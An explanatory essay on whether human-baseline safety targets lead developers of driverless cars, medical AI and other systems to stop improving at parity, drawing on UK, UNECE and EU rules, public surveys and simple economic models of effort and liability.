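# Whether human-baseline safety targets cause AI developers to stop at parity

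## What a human-baseline safety target is and what is claimed about it

A human-baseline safety target is a rule, trial criterion or company goal under which an artificial intelligence (AI) system counts as safe enough once it does at least as well as people doing the same task. Regulators and companies tend to use such targets where machines take over work that people already do imperfectly. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that both United Nations Regulation 157 and the European Union's 2022 rules for automated driving take human driving performance as the baseline for acceptable risk. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on mammograms (breast X-rays) of 115,973 women from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Their main test was whether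 the system's sensitivity (the share of cancers it caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women it correctly cleared) were each no more than five percentage points below those of the first specialist to read the mammograms. In content moderation, a platform might let software remove posts unsupervised once it makes no more wrong decisions than the platform's paid moderators.

The worry about these targets is that developers will stop improving safety once they meet them. Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought it sensible to allow driverless cars on the road once they were safer than the average driver. But Kalra warned in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that such a rule could tempt manufacturers to build cars "only as safe as required" when they could have built safer ones. Marco Conner, policy counsel to the campaign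 group Families for Safe Streets, wrote in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that measuring automated cars against the average driver is like judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt.

The human baseline is the measured error or harm rate of a specified group of people doing the same task as the AI system under comparable conditions. The system reaches parity when its measured rate equals that baseline. Overshoot is performance clearly better than the target requires.

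"Under comparable conditions" is the part of the definition that causes the most trouble. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) had an unusually good baseline, because 1,258 trained NHS readers had between them read the same 600 cases as the AI. The average reader caught 87.5% of the cancerous breasts, whereas the first reader in the study by Kelly and colleagues caught 43.7% of cancers. The figures differ so much because the studies chose cases and counted cancers differently. The 600 cases came from test sets deliberately stocked with known cancers, while Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those that nobody found until the next screening round. When they counted only the cancers found at the screening itself, the sensitivity of Google's system rose from 54.1%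 to 91.3%.

Published baselines often omit the details readers need to spot such things. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks for AI models that work with images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated how long people had to answer.

### Which human?

A target of "as good as a human" is incomplete unless it specifies which human. The options, from the most lenient to what is usually the strictest, are the average person, an unimpaired and careful person, a specialist, the best specialist, and a team of two readers who check the same case.

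The average driver's safety record is worse than the phrase "average driver" suggests, because it includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Koopman (2024), an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, links 28% of road deaths to alcohol or other intoxication, 26% to speed and 9% to distraction. These categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added. If intoxicated drivers cover only a small part of the total mileage, leaving them out of the comparison lowers the permitted death rate by roughly a quarter. Safety also varies with age, and by Koopman's figures a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old.

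This is why the British government, in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), ranks its "careful and competent" driver above the average one. Developers can set the strictness more finely. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its software in simulated conflicts with a model of an attentive driver. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), shifting one parameter of the model's response time works much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers.

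In medicine, the lowest human baseline is a specialist, not a layperson. The baseline can also be a team, because the NHS has two people read every mammogram. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* therefore compared one human plus the AI with two humans, with a further review to settle disputed cases.

An invented example from content moderation shows how far the choice can move the target. Suppose software misses 100 of 1,000 harmful posts.

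| Comparator | Harmful posts missed | Does the software reach parity? |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 300 | Yes |
| Careful, rested user | 200 | Yes |
| Trained moderator | 120 | Yes |
| Best moderator on the staff | 60 | No |
| Two trained moderators, either of whom can flag a post | 14 to 120 | Depends on their overlap |

The same software is three times as good as one human and much worse than another. The range in the bottom row depends on whether the two moderators miss the same posts. If each independently misses 12% of 1,000 posts, both will miss only 12% of 12%, or about 14 posts. If they have the same blind spots, the second moderator adds nothing and the pair misses 120. So a team is not always the strictest comparator. In the screening data from Kelly and colleagues, adding a second reader raised the target surprisingly little. For invasive cancers, the first reader's sensitivity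 was 0.43, and that of the readers' joint decision was 0.46.

A target that sets only the miss rate or only the false-alarm rate leaves the other unconstrained. A developer can reduce misses by lowering a classifier's operating point, the score cut-off at which it flags a case, but this causes more false alarms. Taib and colleagues found that their AI caught 88.7% of cancerous breasts at the manufacturer's cut-off. A lower cut-off raised this to 92.1% but reduced specificity from 87.4% to about 79%, the human level.

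Differences in equipment can also distort the comparison. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine an automated fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human traffic, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking that many older cars lack. The fleet beats the human baseline even though a person driving the same new car would be safer than the computer.

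### Three claims in one

Critics tend to present three claims against parity as a single argument, but any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The stopping claim is that developers cease to improve a system's safety once it reaches parity. The economist Herbert Simon's word for this kind of behaviour is satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough and then ceasing to look for a better one. (A company that calculates everything to the last cent might stop at the same point, if further safety cost more than it earned. From outside the two are hard to tell apart.)

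The failure-mix claim concerns the share of each kind of error in the total. It holds that the errors left at parity are of kinds that people rarely make. Koopman and Widen give a deliberately extreme illustration, in which road deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Hardly anyone would accept that outcome, despite the lower total. For language models, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that the errors differ from human ones more in their weirdness than in their number or gravity. People who get calculus wrong know they are weak at it, while a chatbot may make an absurd error about something simple with full confidence. Their evidence is a set of examples from the chatbots of early 2025, which shows that strange errors existed but not what share of the total they made up.

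The correlation claim is that failures strike many people at once. Correlated failures are errors that tend to happen together because systems share software, data, infrastructure or blind spots. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 365 injury crashes a year, roughly one a day. A driverless fleet that covers the same mileage with 365 crashes is at parity, even if 300 of them happen on one afternoon after a faulty update and put far more strain on hospitals than one crash a day would. Koopman and Widen name a bad software update, a power cut that darkens traffic signals and an overloaded mobile network as events that could cause so many crashes at once.

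Schneier and Sanders also write that AI errors do not cluster around particular topics. They are describing how a single model's errors spread across subjects, which is compatible with the correlation claim. A model whose errors have no pattern by subject can still give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question.

Whether a developer stops at parity is a separate question from how its system fails. One developer could keep improving for years and still have a few strange, simultaneous failures left, while another could stop at parity with a system that fails much as people do. The target is also less closely connected to the mix and correlation of failures than to stopping. Software that runs in every car of a fleet can fail in every car at once, with or without a human-baseline target. The target might leave such failures in place, since a total error rate gives a developer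 no more credit for removing them than for removing any others.

### Entry requirement, goal and limit on effort

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three things. A minimum for entry is the level of safety a system must reach before it goes into use. A goal is the level the developer or regulator eventually wants to reach. A limit on effort is the point past which a developer stops spending money on safety. No safety law sets such a limit, so if one exists, it will be in budgets and staffing plans.

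Koopman and Widen report that a 2017 rule from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving makes licensing conditional on at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving, and names the complete prevention of harm as the long-term objective. The British draft also describes its standard as a minimum. Nothing in either text encourages developers to stop at the minimum. The claim that they stop must therefore be that the minimum becomes a limit in practice, which the wording of the texts cannot settle.

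There is a good case for parity as an entry requirement, whatever happens afterwards, because human drivers go on killing people while regulators wait for something better. Kalra even considered allowing cars slightly worse than human drivers, because developers might learn faster on real roads and save more lives in the end, though a public backlash could also end the industry. The British government expects a standard above "careful and competent" to delay deployment and its safety benefits.

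The critics propose a stricter target that is also measured against human driving. Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* asks for at least a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes before full commercial use, and for performance no worse than human driving in any single operating environment. Conner calls this "a floor, not a ceiling". But if developers stop improving safety once they meet a minimum, we would expect them to stop at a tenfold reduction too. That would be far better than stopping at parity, though the objection to thresholds as such would still apply.

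### What each claim predicts

If developers stop at parity, their results should cluster there. Economists call this bunching, which means that more results fall at or just past a threshold than one would expect without it. The comparison is essential because some results will fall near the threshold by chance. Development Impact's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a World Bank guide to the method, describes how analysts usually make it. They fit a smooth curve to the results far from the threshold, extend it through the area near the threshold, and compare it with the actual results there. The method was developed to study taxation, as Kleven's *Bunching* (2016) notes, and tax offices have records on huge numbers of people. With only a handful of driverless fleets, an analyst would have very little data to fit a curve to.

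In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) argue that a threshold pushes those below it to improve but gives those above it a reason to let their performance slip. In its strong form, then, the stopping claim implies that developers who have passed the human baseline will fall back toward it. Bevan and Hood also describe a ratchet effect, familiar from Soviet planning, in which managers avoid beating a target by much because planners will base next year's target on this year's result. A fixed human baseline should largely avoid this problem because a developer's own record does not raise it. The problem would return if regulators raised the required minimum whenever the industry did well.

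If the claim is right, a developer's safety gains should flatten after it reaches parity. *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026), a newsletter review of the tenfold proposal by a writer who contributed to it, cites Waymo's figure of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks over more than 220 million driverless miles. At least one developer therefore went well past parity, which counts against the claim that every developer stops there. The figure doesn't show whether other developers stop at parity, or whether Waymo would have gone further under a stricter target.

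If the target contributes to the mix of failures, the failure-mix claim predicts that developers will neglect harms the target does not count. Bevan and Hood call this output distortion. Under a target for injury crashes, the evidence would be slow progress on blocked crosswalks or on cars that pass stopped school buses without hitting anyone, while the injury figures improve. The correlation claim predicts more failures in the same hour or from the same cause than independent errors would produce. The target would be partly responsible only if developers also neglected protections against these clusters, such as releasing an update to a few cars first, because such protections barely improve the yearly total.

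### Other reasons for progress to flatten

A curve that flattens after parity is weak evidence for the stopping claim, because at least three other processes can draw the same curve.

Engineers fix the common and simple faults early, so each later gain takes more work. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a blog essay in favour of rapid deployment, assumes that automated cars can become at least five times as safe as the average human but, because of diminishing returns, not much more than ten times. These figures are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, progress will slow under any target.

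Developers also move into harder conditions. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. If a fleet with the same fivefold difference in risk had driven only on the safest roads and then began driving half its miles on the most dangerous, its average risk would triple with no change in skill. The developer would have to cut the risk on every road by two-thirds to keep the average where it was, and the published average would show none of that improvement. Comparing the fleet with a human baseline for each type of road corrects this, but only for conditions that somebody has recorded.

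Finally, other people cause crashes. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes an automated car stopped at a traffic signal, surrounded by queued vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car's software can do little to prevent that crash. If other road users cause 20 of every 100 crashes in ways the car cannot avoid, even a flawless car would still have those 20.

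The position of the plateau helps to distinguish these explanations. If developers stop because they have met the target, the plateau should be at the threshold, and it should move if a regulator changes the benchmark from the average driver to a careful one. The position of a plateau caused by diminishing returns or other people's mistakes would depend on the engineering or the traffic, and would match parity only by coincidence.

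Even a plateau at parity would not prove that the target caused it. Proving that requires an estimate of what the same developers would have done without the target. Bevan and Hood had something close to this for hospitals. They treat the UK countries as a natural experiment, because England published ratings and punished failure while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not. Such comparisons are harder to find for AI. A developer that sells one system in several countries may build it to the strictest country's rule, so places without a target get the same product as places with one. Lawsuits, insurers and rival firms also affect safety whether or not there is a target, and an analyst would have to control for them. Parity is also hard to observe when the harm is rare. Kalra calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that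 it was at least as safe as American drivers.

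## What laws, companies and the public ask for

### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law sets a human baseline for the safety of automated vehicles. Section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them.

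A driverless fleet could have a lower death rate per mile than ordinary drivers and still not reduce total deaths. Suppose ordinary drivers cause 10 deaths per billion miles, careful drivers cause 7, and the fleet drives a billion miles as safely as careful drivers. If all those miles replace ordinary driving, three fewer people die. If half of them are new trips, or trips that people used to make by train at almost no risk, the fleet causes 7 deaths where ordinary drivers would have caused 5.

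The Act leaves the choice between "equivalent" and "higher" to the government. In its draft principles, published in *Automated vehicles* in June 2026, the government chose "equivalent" and called this the minimum. It gave three reasons for not going higher. The first was that a higher standard would delay deployment and its benefits. The second was that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent driving that an inspector could measure. When the government asked people to describe driving above that standard, many of the behaviours they listed were ones they had already given for careful and competent drivers. The third was alignment with a new regulation from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which uses the same comparator. A stricter British rule would place demands on developers that they do not face elsewhere.

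The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the government found no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. A higher standard is also easy to define numerically, as the tenfold proposal from Families for Safe Streets shows, but proving that a fleet meets it is hard.

That difficulty is largely why the government refused a numerical target. Respondents had suggested requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance matching a top percentile of them. But Britain has no driverless cars running at scale, and small trials will not produce enough data for a statistically significant answer in the short to medium term. Kalra's figure of 275 million miles without a death indicates how much data is needed. Collision rates also differ between types of road, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. The minister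 also has to decide whether to authorise a car before it has built up a crash record.

The draft therefore describes how a car should behave. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with the emergency services. The government reasons that if cars behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible but untested, and anyone who accepts the failure-mix claim will doubt it, because a car could pass every test an examiner can devise and still fail in a way no learner driver has. The draft partly addresses this worry with a principle against "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", though Koopman and Widen's criteria are much wider. Under another principle, developers who use human data must compare their cars with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in comparable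 locations and circumstances.

People have disagreed about the level for years. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, put forward three options:

1. no less safe than a competent and careful driver;
2. no less safe than a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault;
3. safer on the whole than the average driver.

Read literally, the second is by far the strictest, since it allows no crash that is the car's fault. It also leaves out crashes that the car could not have prevented, such as when a distracted truck driver runs into a stationary queue. Everyone who replied to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. The Commissions recommended that the minister set the standard.

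The previous government then proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a more ambitious standard, but others feared that automated cars could not reach even this one, or that reaching it would not reduce collisions.

A further call for evidence in 2025 drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, including 11 safety and road-user groups and seven vehicle or technology companies. According to the government's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles*, those who disagreed with its approach commonly objected that comparison with human drivers, especially average ones, risks "cementing an unambitious or poorly defined standard". Several pointed to rail and aviation, where the public expects far more than it expects of motorists. Some wanted regulators to check the quality of a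 developer's engineering first and compare its cars with human drivers later, once there was enough road data.

Others called for periodic reassessment or for ratings like those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars stars for safety. Ratings are the suggestion most relevant to the claim that developers stop at parity, because a developer gets no credit for exceeding a pass mark but might sell more cars with a fifth star.

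The Act does put some pressure on developers who have already passed. The transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform, including whether their performance is consistent with the principles. The secretary may also suspend or withdraw an authorisation, or impose a fine, if a vehicle commits a traffic infraction, meaning anything that would be an offence or earn a penalty charge if a person were driving. These powers do not depend on a comparison with human drivers, so a developer whose fleet ran red lights exactly as often as careful people do could still be fined. How much pressure this adds depends on how ministers use the powers, which they have not yet had the chance to do.

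The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published the next day, ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, supported the draft but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics. The government had not published a response by early December. Under the Act, the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until then. The British minimum has therefore not yet bound developers, though some may be designing cars with it in mind.

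Raising the minimum later would be easier than setting it, because a revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A government could tighten the standard this way, but it would need a new Act to aim below the careful and competent level.

### The international, European and German rules

The UNECE regulation sets much the same standard for a far larger market. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among its supporters.

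UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, while the British government, writing a week before the vote, expected early 2027. The later date seems more likely for countries that apply UN vehicle regulations directly, because the 1958 treaty behind those regulations gives governments six months to object.

Manufacturers comply mostly by presenting arguments and evidence. In a session report included in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management system, its monitoring of cars in service, and its safety case (a structured argument that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk).

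This gives the manufacturer considerable say over which human it has to match. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance, recorded in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that would ask manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They could build a model of a reference driver or work from a list of behaviours. The Dutch vehicle authority has considered a third approach for automated lane-keeping, which compares the system with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement at quite different levels of safety. UNECE was still revising the guidance in September.

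The European Union's rule is closer to plain parity. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires fully automated vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk, which it defines as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as the human-driven one it replaces would therefore pass. Because the definition covers overall risk, on its own it would allow a fleet to cause more cyclist deaths if fewer passenger deaths offset them.

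An annex requires manufacturers to set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art in technology. The last item matters to whether developers stop at parity, because the state of the art improves when any developer improves. But manufacturers only have to take it into account and don't have to match it.

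The British government would not suggest a figure, but a footnote to the same annex gives an indicative one of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American death rate behind Kalra's calculation. The figure may therefore be considerably stricter than the definition it is meant to serve, depending on the assumed speed and the country used for comparison. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

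Nobody could verify the figure quickly from deaths alone. A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets it. Since 2022 the EU has limited most approvals of fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations of each type per year. That many vehicles driving day and night for a year would log about 13 million hours.

The EU regulation also contains requirements that no human could meet. One concerns a vehicle that cuts in ahead of the automated one. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

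*v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2,

where *v* is the closing speed, *β* the maximum deceleration, *ρ* the delay before emergency braking starts and *τ* the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car the regulation sets *β* at 6 metres per second squared, *ρ* at 0.1 seconds and *τ* at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, or 16.7 metres per second, this gives 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 1.64 seconds. Elsewhere the regulation assumes that other traffic takes 1.5 seconds to react. With that delay the answer would be 3.04 seconds. Whenever between 1.64 and 3.04 seconds remain, then, the automated car must avoid a crash that a driver with the slower reaction could not avoid by braking. (The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.)

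The EU has dropped the human comparison almost entirely for automated parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for valet-parking systems to be sold in unlimited numbers. These systems may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. Legislators can evidently demand more than parity where speeds are low and the vehicle can always stop. The same amendment left the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged.

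In its comments on the draft of the 2022 regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for the required level of safety to become stricter over time, with a commitment to periodic review. It also wanted that level to cover serious injuries as well as deaths, but the indicative figure in the final text counts only deaths.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission set the condition that automated driving must at least somewhat reduce harm compared with human driving, and called this a "positive balance of risks". Engineers now usually write "positive risk balance" and mean something slightly weaker, that automated driving must cause no more harm overall than the human driving it replaces.

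| Rule | Human comparator | Minimum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| British draft principles, 2026 | Careful and competent driver | Equivalent safety | Ten principles, mostly on behaviour |
| UNECE regulation, 2026 | Competent and careful driver | At least equivalent safety | Manufacturer's safety case, then monitoring in service |
| EU regulation, 2022 | Manually driven vehicle in a comparable service | No increase in overall risk | Manufacturer's own criteria, set scenarios and an indicative death rate |
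| German ethics commission, 2017 | Human driving | Some reduction in harm | An ethical guideline with no test attached |

These standards differ enough that the stopping claim could be tested in future. If developers stop at the required minimum, those who build only for the EU definition should settle at a lower level of safety than those who have to match a careful driver. This difference will be harder to observe if most manufacturers build to the UNECE regulation everywhere.

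### Frontier AI developers

A carmaker has to show that its software drives as well as a person. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also compare their systems with people, but mostly to judge marginal risk, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than they already could with other tools.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested how much the model helped people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a dangerous level of assistance and released the model with stricter safeguards. Exceeding the baseline was therefore a reason to add protection, whereas under a rule for self-driving cars, reaching the baseline allows a company to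 deploy.

The main criticism of marginal risk is that the baseline can move. If a developer compares each model with whatever is available at the time, including its rivals' latest models, every release may look harmless. But if each new model makes a malicious user 20% more capable than the previous one did, then after ten releases the user is about six times as capable as at the start.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons, measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. But it also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

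A moving baseline has some merit, because if dangerous knowledge has become easy to find, withholding one model protects nobody and denies users its benefits. But AI developers themselves cause much of the movement. Each frontier release adds to what people can already do, which loosens the baseline, whereas an updated baseline for driving would usually become stricter because newer cars have automatic braking and their drivers crash less.

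These policies are weak evidence about stopping at parity, because few of their thresholds define a safe enough model as one that errs no more often than a person. They do show that a developer can meet a relative target without making anything safer, if the world it compares itself with becomes more dangerous.

### What clinicians and the public ask for

Surveys tend to find that people want machines to be safer than humans, sometimes by a very large margin. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, showed 499 respondents different levels of traffic risk, some attributed to self-driving vehicles and some to human drivers, and asked whether each was acceptable. Instead of asking for a safety target directly, they fitted a curve for each kind of vehicle and compared the risks that the same share of people would accept. Self-driving vehicles had to be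 four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. For half of the respondents to accept the risk more fully, it had to be about a hundred times lower than current traffic risk.

Making a system four or five times as safe as humans is achievable, but a hundred times may not be, so a regulator who wants to follow public opinion has to decide which kind of acceptance to aim for. The method also relies on people having an intuitive sense of the difference between very small probabilities, which most of us lack.

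*How Safe Is Safe Enough? Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Extreme Safety Demands for Self-Driving Cars* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) traces such demands to two biases, based on three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. People distrust algorithms, and most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes she is safer than 80% of other drivers would expect a car that is only slightly safer than average to drive less safely than she does. Her demand for a safer car is reasonable given that belief, though the belief may be wrong. This finding also suggests that "safer than the average driver" is a poor way to sell a car, whatever its merits as a rule.

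Hospital staff showed a similar, smaller gap. *Should Artificial Intelligence Have Lower Acceptable Error Rates Than Humans?* (Lenskjold et al., 2023) surveyed employees of a Danish radiology department that had begun using an algorithm to assess knee osteoarthritis. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI, which is 40% fewer errors. An algorithm that only matched the error rate they accepted from humans would have fallen well short of their standard for AI. The survey covered one department and followed a case in which the algorithm had misclassified a patient, so the staff may have been unusually wary.

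Surveys of doctors also often have low response rates. Scheetz and colleagues (2021) surveyed eye specialists, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand, and 71% of the 632 who replied expected AI to improve their field. The response rate was 20.4% among the eye specialists and 5.1% in the college of radiologists. Doctors who reply to a survey about AI probably have stronger views on it than those who don't. Their optimism about AI also doesn't show how many errors they would tolerate from it.

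Patients may care more about the type of error than the total. Viberg Johansson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital that was running a trial of AI in breast screening. The women would rather put up with the worry of being called back more often than risk a missed cancer, and they wanted a radiologist to stay involved. The sample is too small to show what Swedish women in general think, but a target for overall accuracy would not capture these women's preference for fewer misses, even with more false alarms.

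For the UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle and its surroundings, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants could question an expert and worked through cards describing road situations. They found "careful and competent" ambiguous but broadly accepted it once they understood that it meant better than the average driver. Many drivers thought most people already drive this way, but many non-drivers disagreed and said they felt unsafe on the roads. When discussing particular incidents, participants often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them altogether.

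The researchers recommended criteria that equate careful and competent with "only the standard of the very best drivers". The draft principles set a much lower standard, since a driver can be sober, attentive and law-abiding without being among the very best. Some members of the public who support the British standard may therefore have a stricter one in mind than the government proposes. Participants also expected the benchmarks to evolve and distrusted safety information that came directly from manufacturers.

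The surveys measure how much safety people say they want. Whether a company supplies that much depends on whether those people can reward or punish the company. A taxi passenger can avoid a firm with a bad reputation, but someone who told a pollster that driverless cars must be five times as safe may still take one when it is raining and the price is low. A woman who attends breast screening does not choose the software, and a pedestrian has no say in which company's cars drive past. The gap between the legal minimum and public demand could push developers well beyond parity or have no effect on them, and this evidence doesn't show which.

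## Economic models of effort at a safety threshold

Whether a developer keeps improving safety after it meets a minimum depends largely on how much it gains from doing so. Economists have studied versions of this problem for decades, mostly for drivers and firms that face lawsuits over accidents. A similar small model shows when developers would stop at parity or go beyond it.

### A developer with a target to meet

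Let a developer choose a level of safety *s*, where a higher number means a safer system, and let *T* be the target. Its profit has three parts:

- It gains a fixed benefit *B* if *s* is at least *T*. This could be permission to run its cars with nobody at the wheel. (A developer below the target can still run them with a human supervisor.)
- It gains *m* for each unit of safety, on either side of the target, from customers who prefer safer products, smaller payouts in court and a better reputation.
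- It pays (*k*/2)*s*² for safety, so each unit costs more than the one before.

Without a target, the developer improves safety until the marginal cost of safety, *ks*, equals the marginal revenue from it, *m*. The developer therefore stops at *s* = *m*/*k*.

With *k* = 10 and a human baseline of *T* = 0.5, a developer with *m* = 2 would choose a safety level of 0.2 in the absence of *B*, for a profit of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. At parity it would earn 1 and pay 1.25, a loss of 0.25 before it collects *B*, so moving up to parity is profitable only if *B* exceeds 0.45. It then stops at exactly 0.5, because further safety would cost 5 per unit and earn only 2.

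A developer with *m* = 8 chooses 0.8 whether or not there is a target. It collects *B* but would have been just as safe without it.

Moving up from *m*/*k* to *T* costs a developer (*k*/2)(*T* − *m*/*k*)² in profit. If *B* is 0.45, every developer that would have chosen a level between 0.2 and 0.5 moves to 0.5, and any that would have chosen less than 0.2 gives up on the target.

A cluster of developers at parity therefore doesn't, by itself, support the claim that the target makes them stop there. In this model, the cluster forms because the target raises weak developers to parity, while strong ones continue past it. An analyst who finds a cluster still has to work out which side of parity the developers came from. There should be unusually few just below parity if the target raised them, and unusually few above it if the target held them back.

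In the model, a higher target can also discourage the weak developer from improving. Suppose *B* is 1. The weak developer will give up 0.45 of profit to reach parity, but reaching 0.8 would cost it 1.8, so it would ignore a target of 0.8 and stay at 0.2. The strictest target it would meet is about 0.65.

### When a target makes systems less safe

The strong developer goes past parity because each unit of safety earns it 8, both below and above the target. A target can make this developer less safe if meeting it reduces those earnings. The most obvious way this could happen is through a compliance shield, a rule that protects a company from lawsuits once it meets an official standard.

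Suppose a shield cuts *m*, the developer's gain per unit of added safety, from 8 to 1 above the target of 0.5. Near the target, added safety costs 5 per unit. This is less than the gain below the target but more than the gain above it, so the developer stops at parity. Without the target, it would have continued to 0.8.

| Developer | No target | Target | Target with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*m* = 2) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
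| Strong (*m* = 8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

With the shield, both developers are at parity. The target raised one developer's safety to that level, and the shield kept the other's from going higher. Their average safety is no better than it would be without a target.

A partial shield would be harder to detect. If *m* falls only from 8 to 6, the strong developer settles at 0.6, which is past parity but less safe than it would have been without the shield. So even overshoot like Waymo's doesn't prove that a target did no harm.

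Such shields exist in some fields. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot bring state-law claims over the safety of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration has approved through its strictest process. Most AI medical devices enter the American market through a less demanding process that does not give their makers this protection. Complying with a federal safety standard generally does not protect a carmaker from liability in the United States either.

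Ordinary negligence law sets a target for care and shields anyone who meets it from paying for an accident. Shavell (2002), an economist at Harvard Law School, gives a numerical example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. An accident would cause a loss of 100, and its probability is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care and 8% with high care. The injurer pays for every accident it causes under strict liability, but under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care, which in this example is moderate care.

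| Care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Injurer's total cost, strict liability | Injurer's total cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Both rules lead to moderate care. More care would not benefit society, because high care would cost 3 more and prevent only 2 in losses. If better technology cuts the cost of high care from 6 to 4, however, the rules lead to different choices. An injurer under strict liability switches to high care, because that lowers its total cost from 13 to 12. An injurer under negligence stays at moderate care, which costs 3 instead of 4, until a court raises the standard.

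This is probably the most defensible version of the stopping claim. It requires a fixed standard, protection from liability for developers who meet it, and a continuing fall in the cost of safety. The last condition is plausible for AI. There is also less reason to think that a human baseline would be the right standard. Shavell assumes that courts set due care at the level that minimises the total cost to society, whereas a human baseline depends on how well people do the job, not on the cost of improving a machine.

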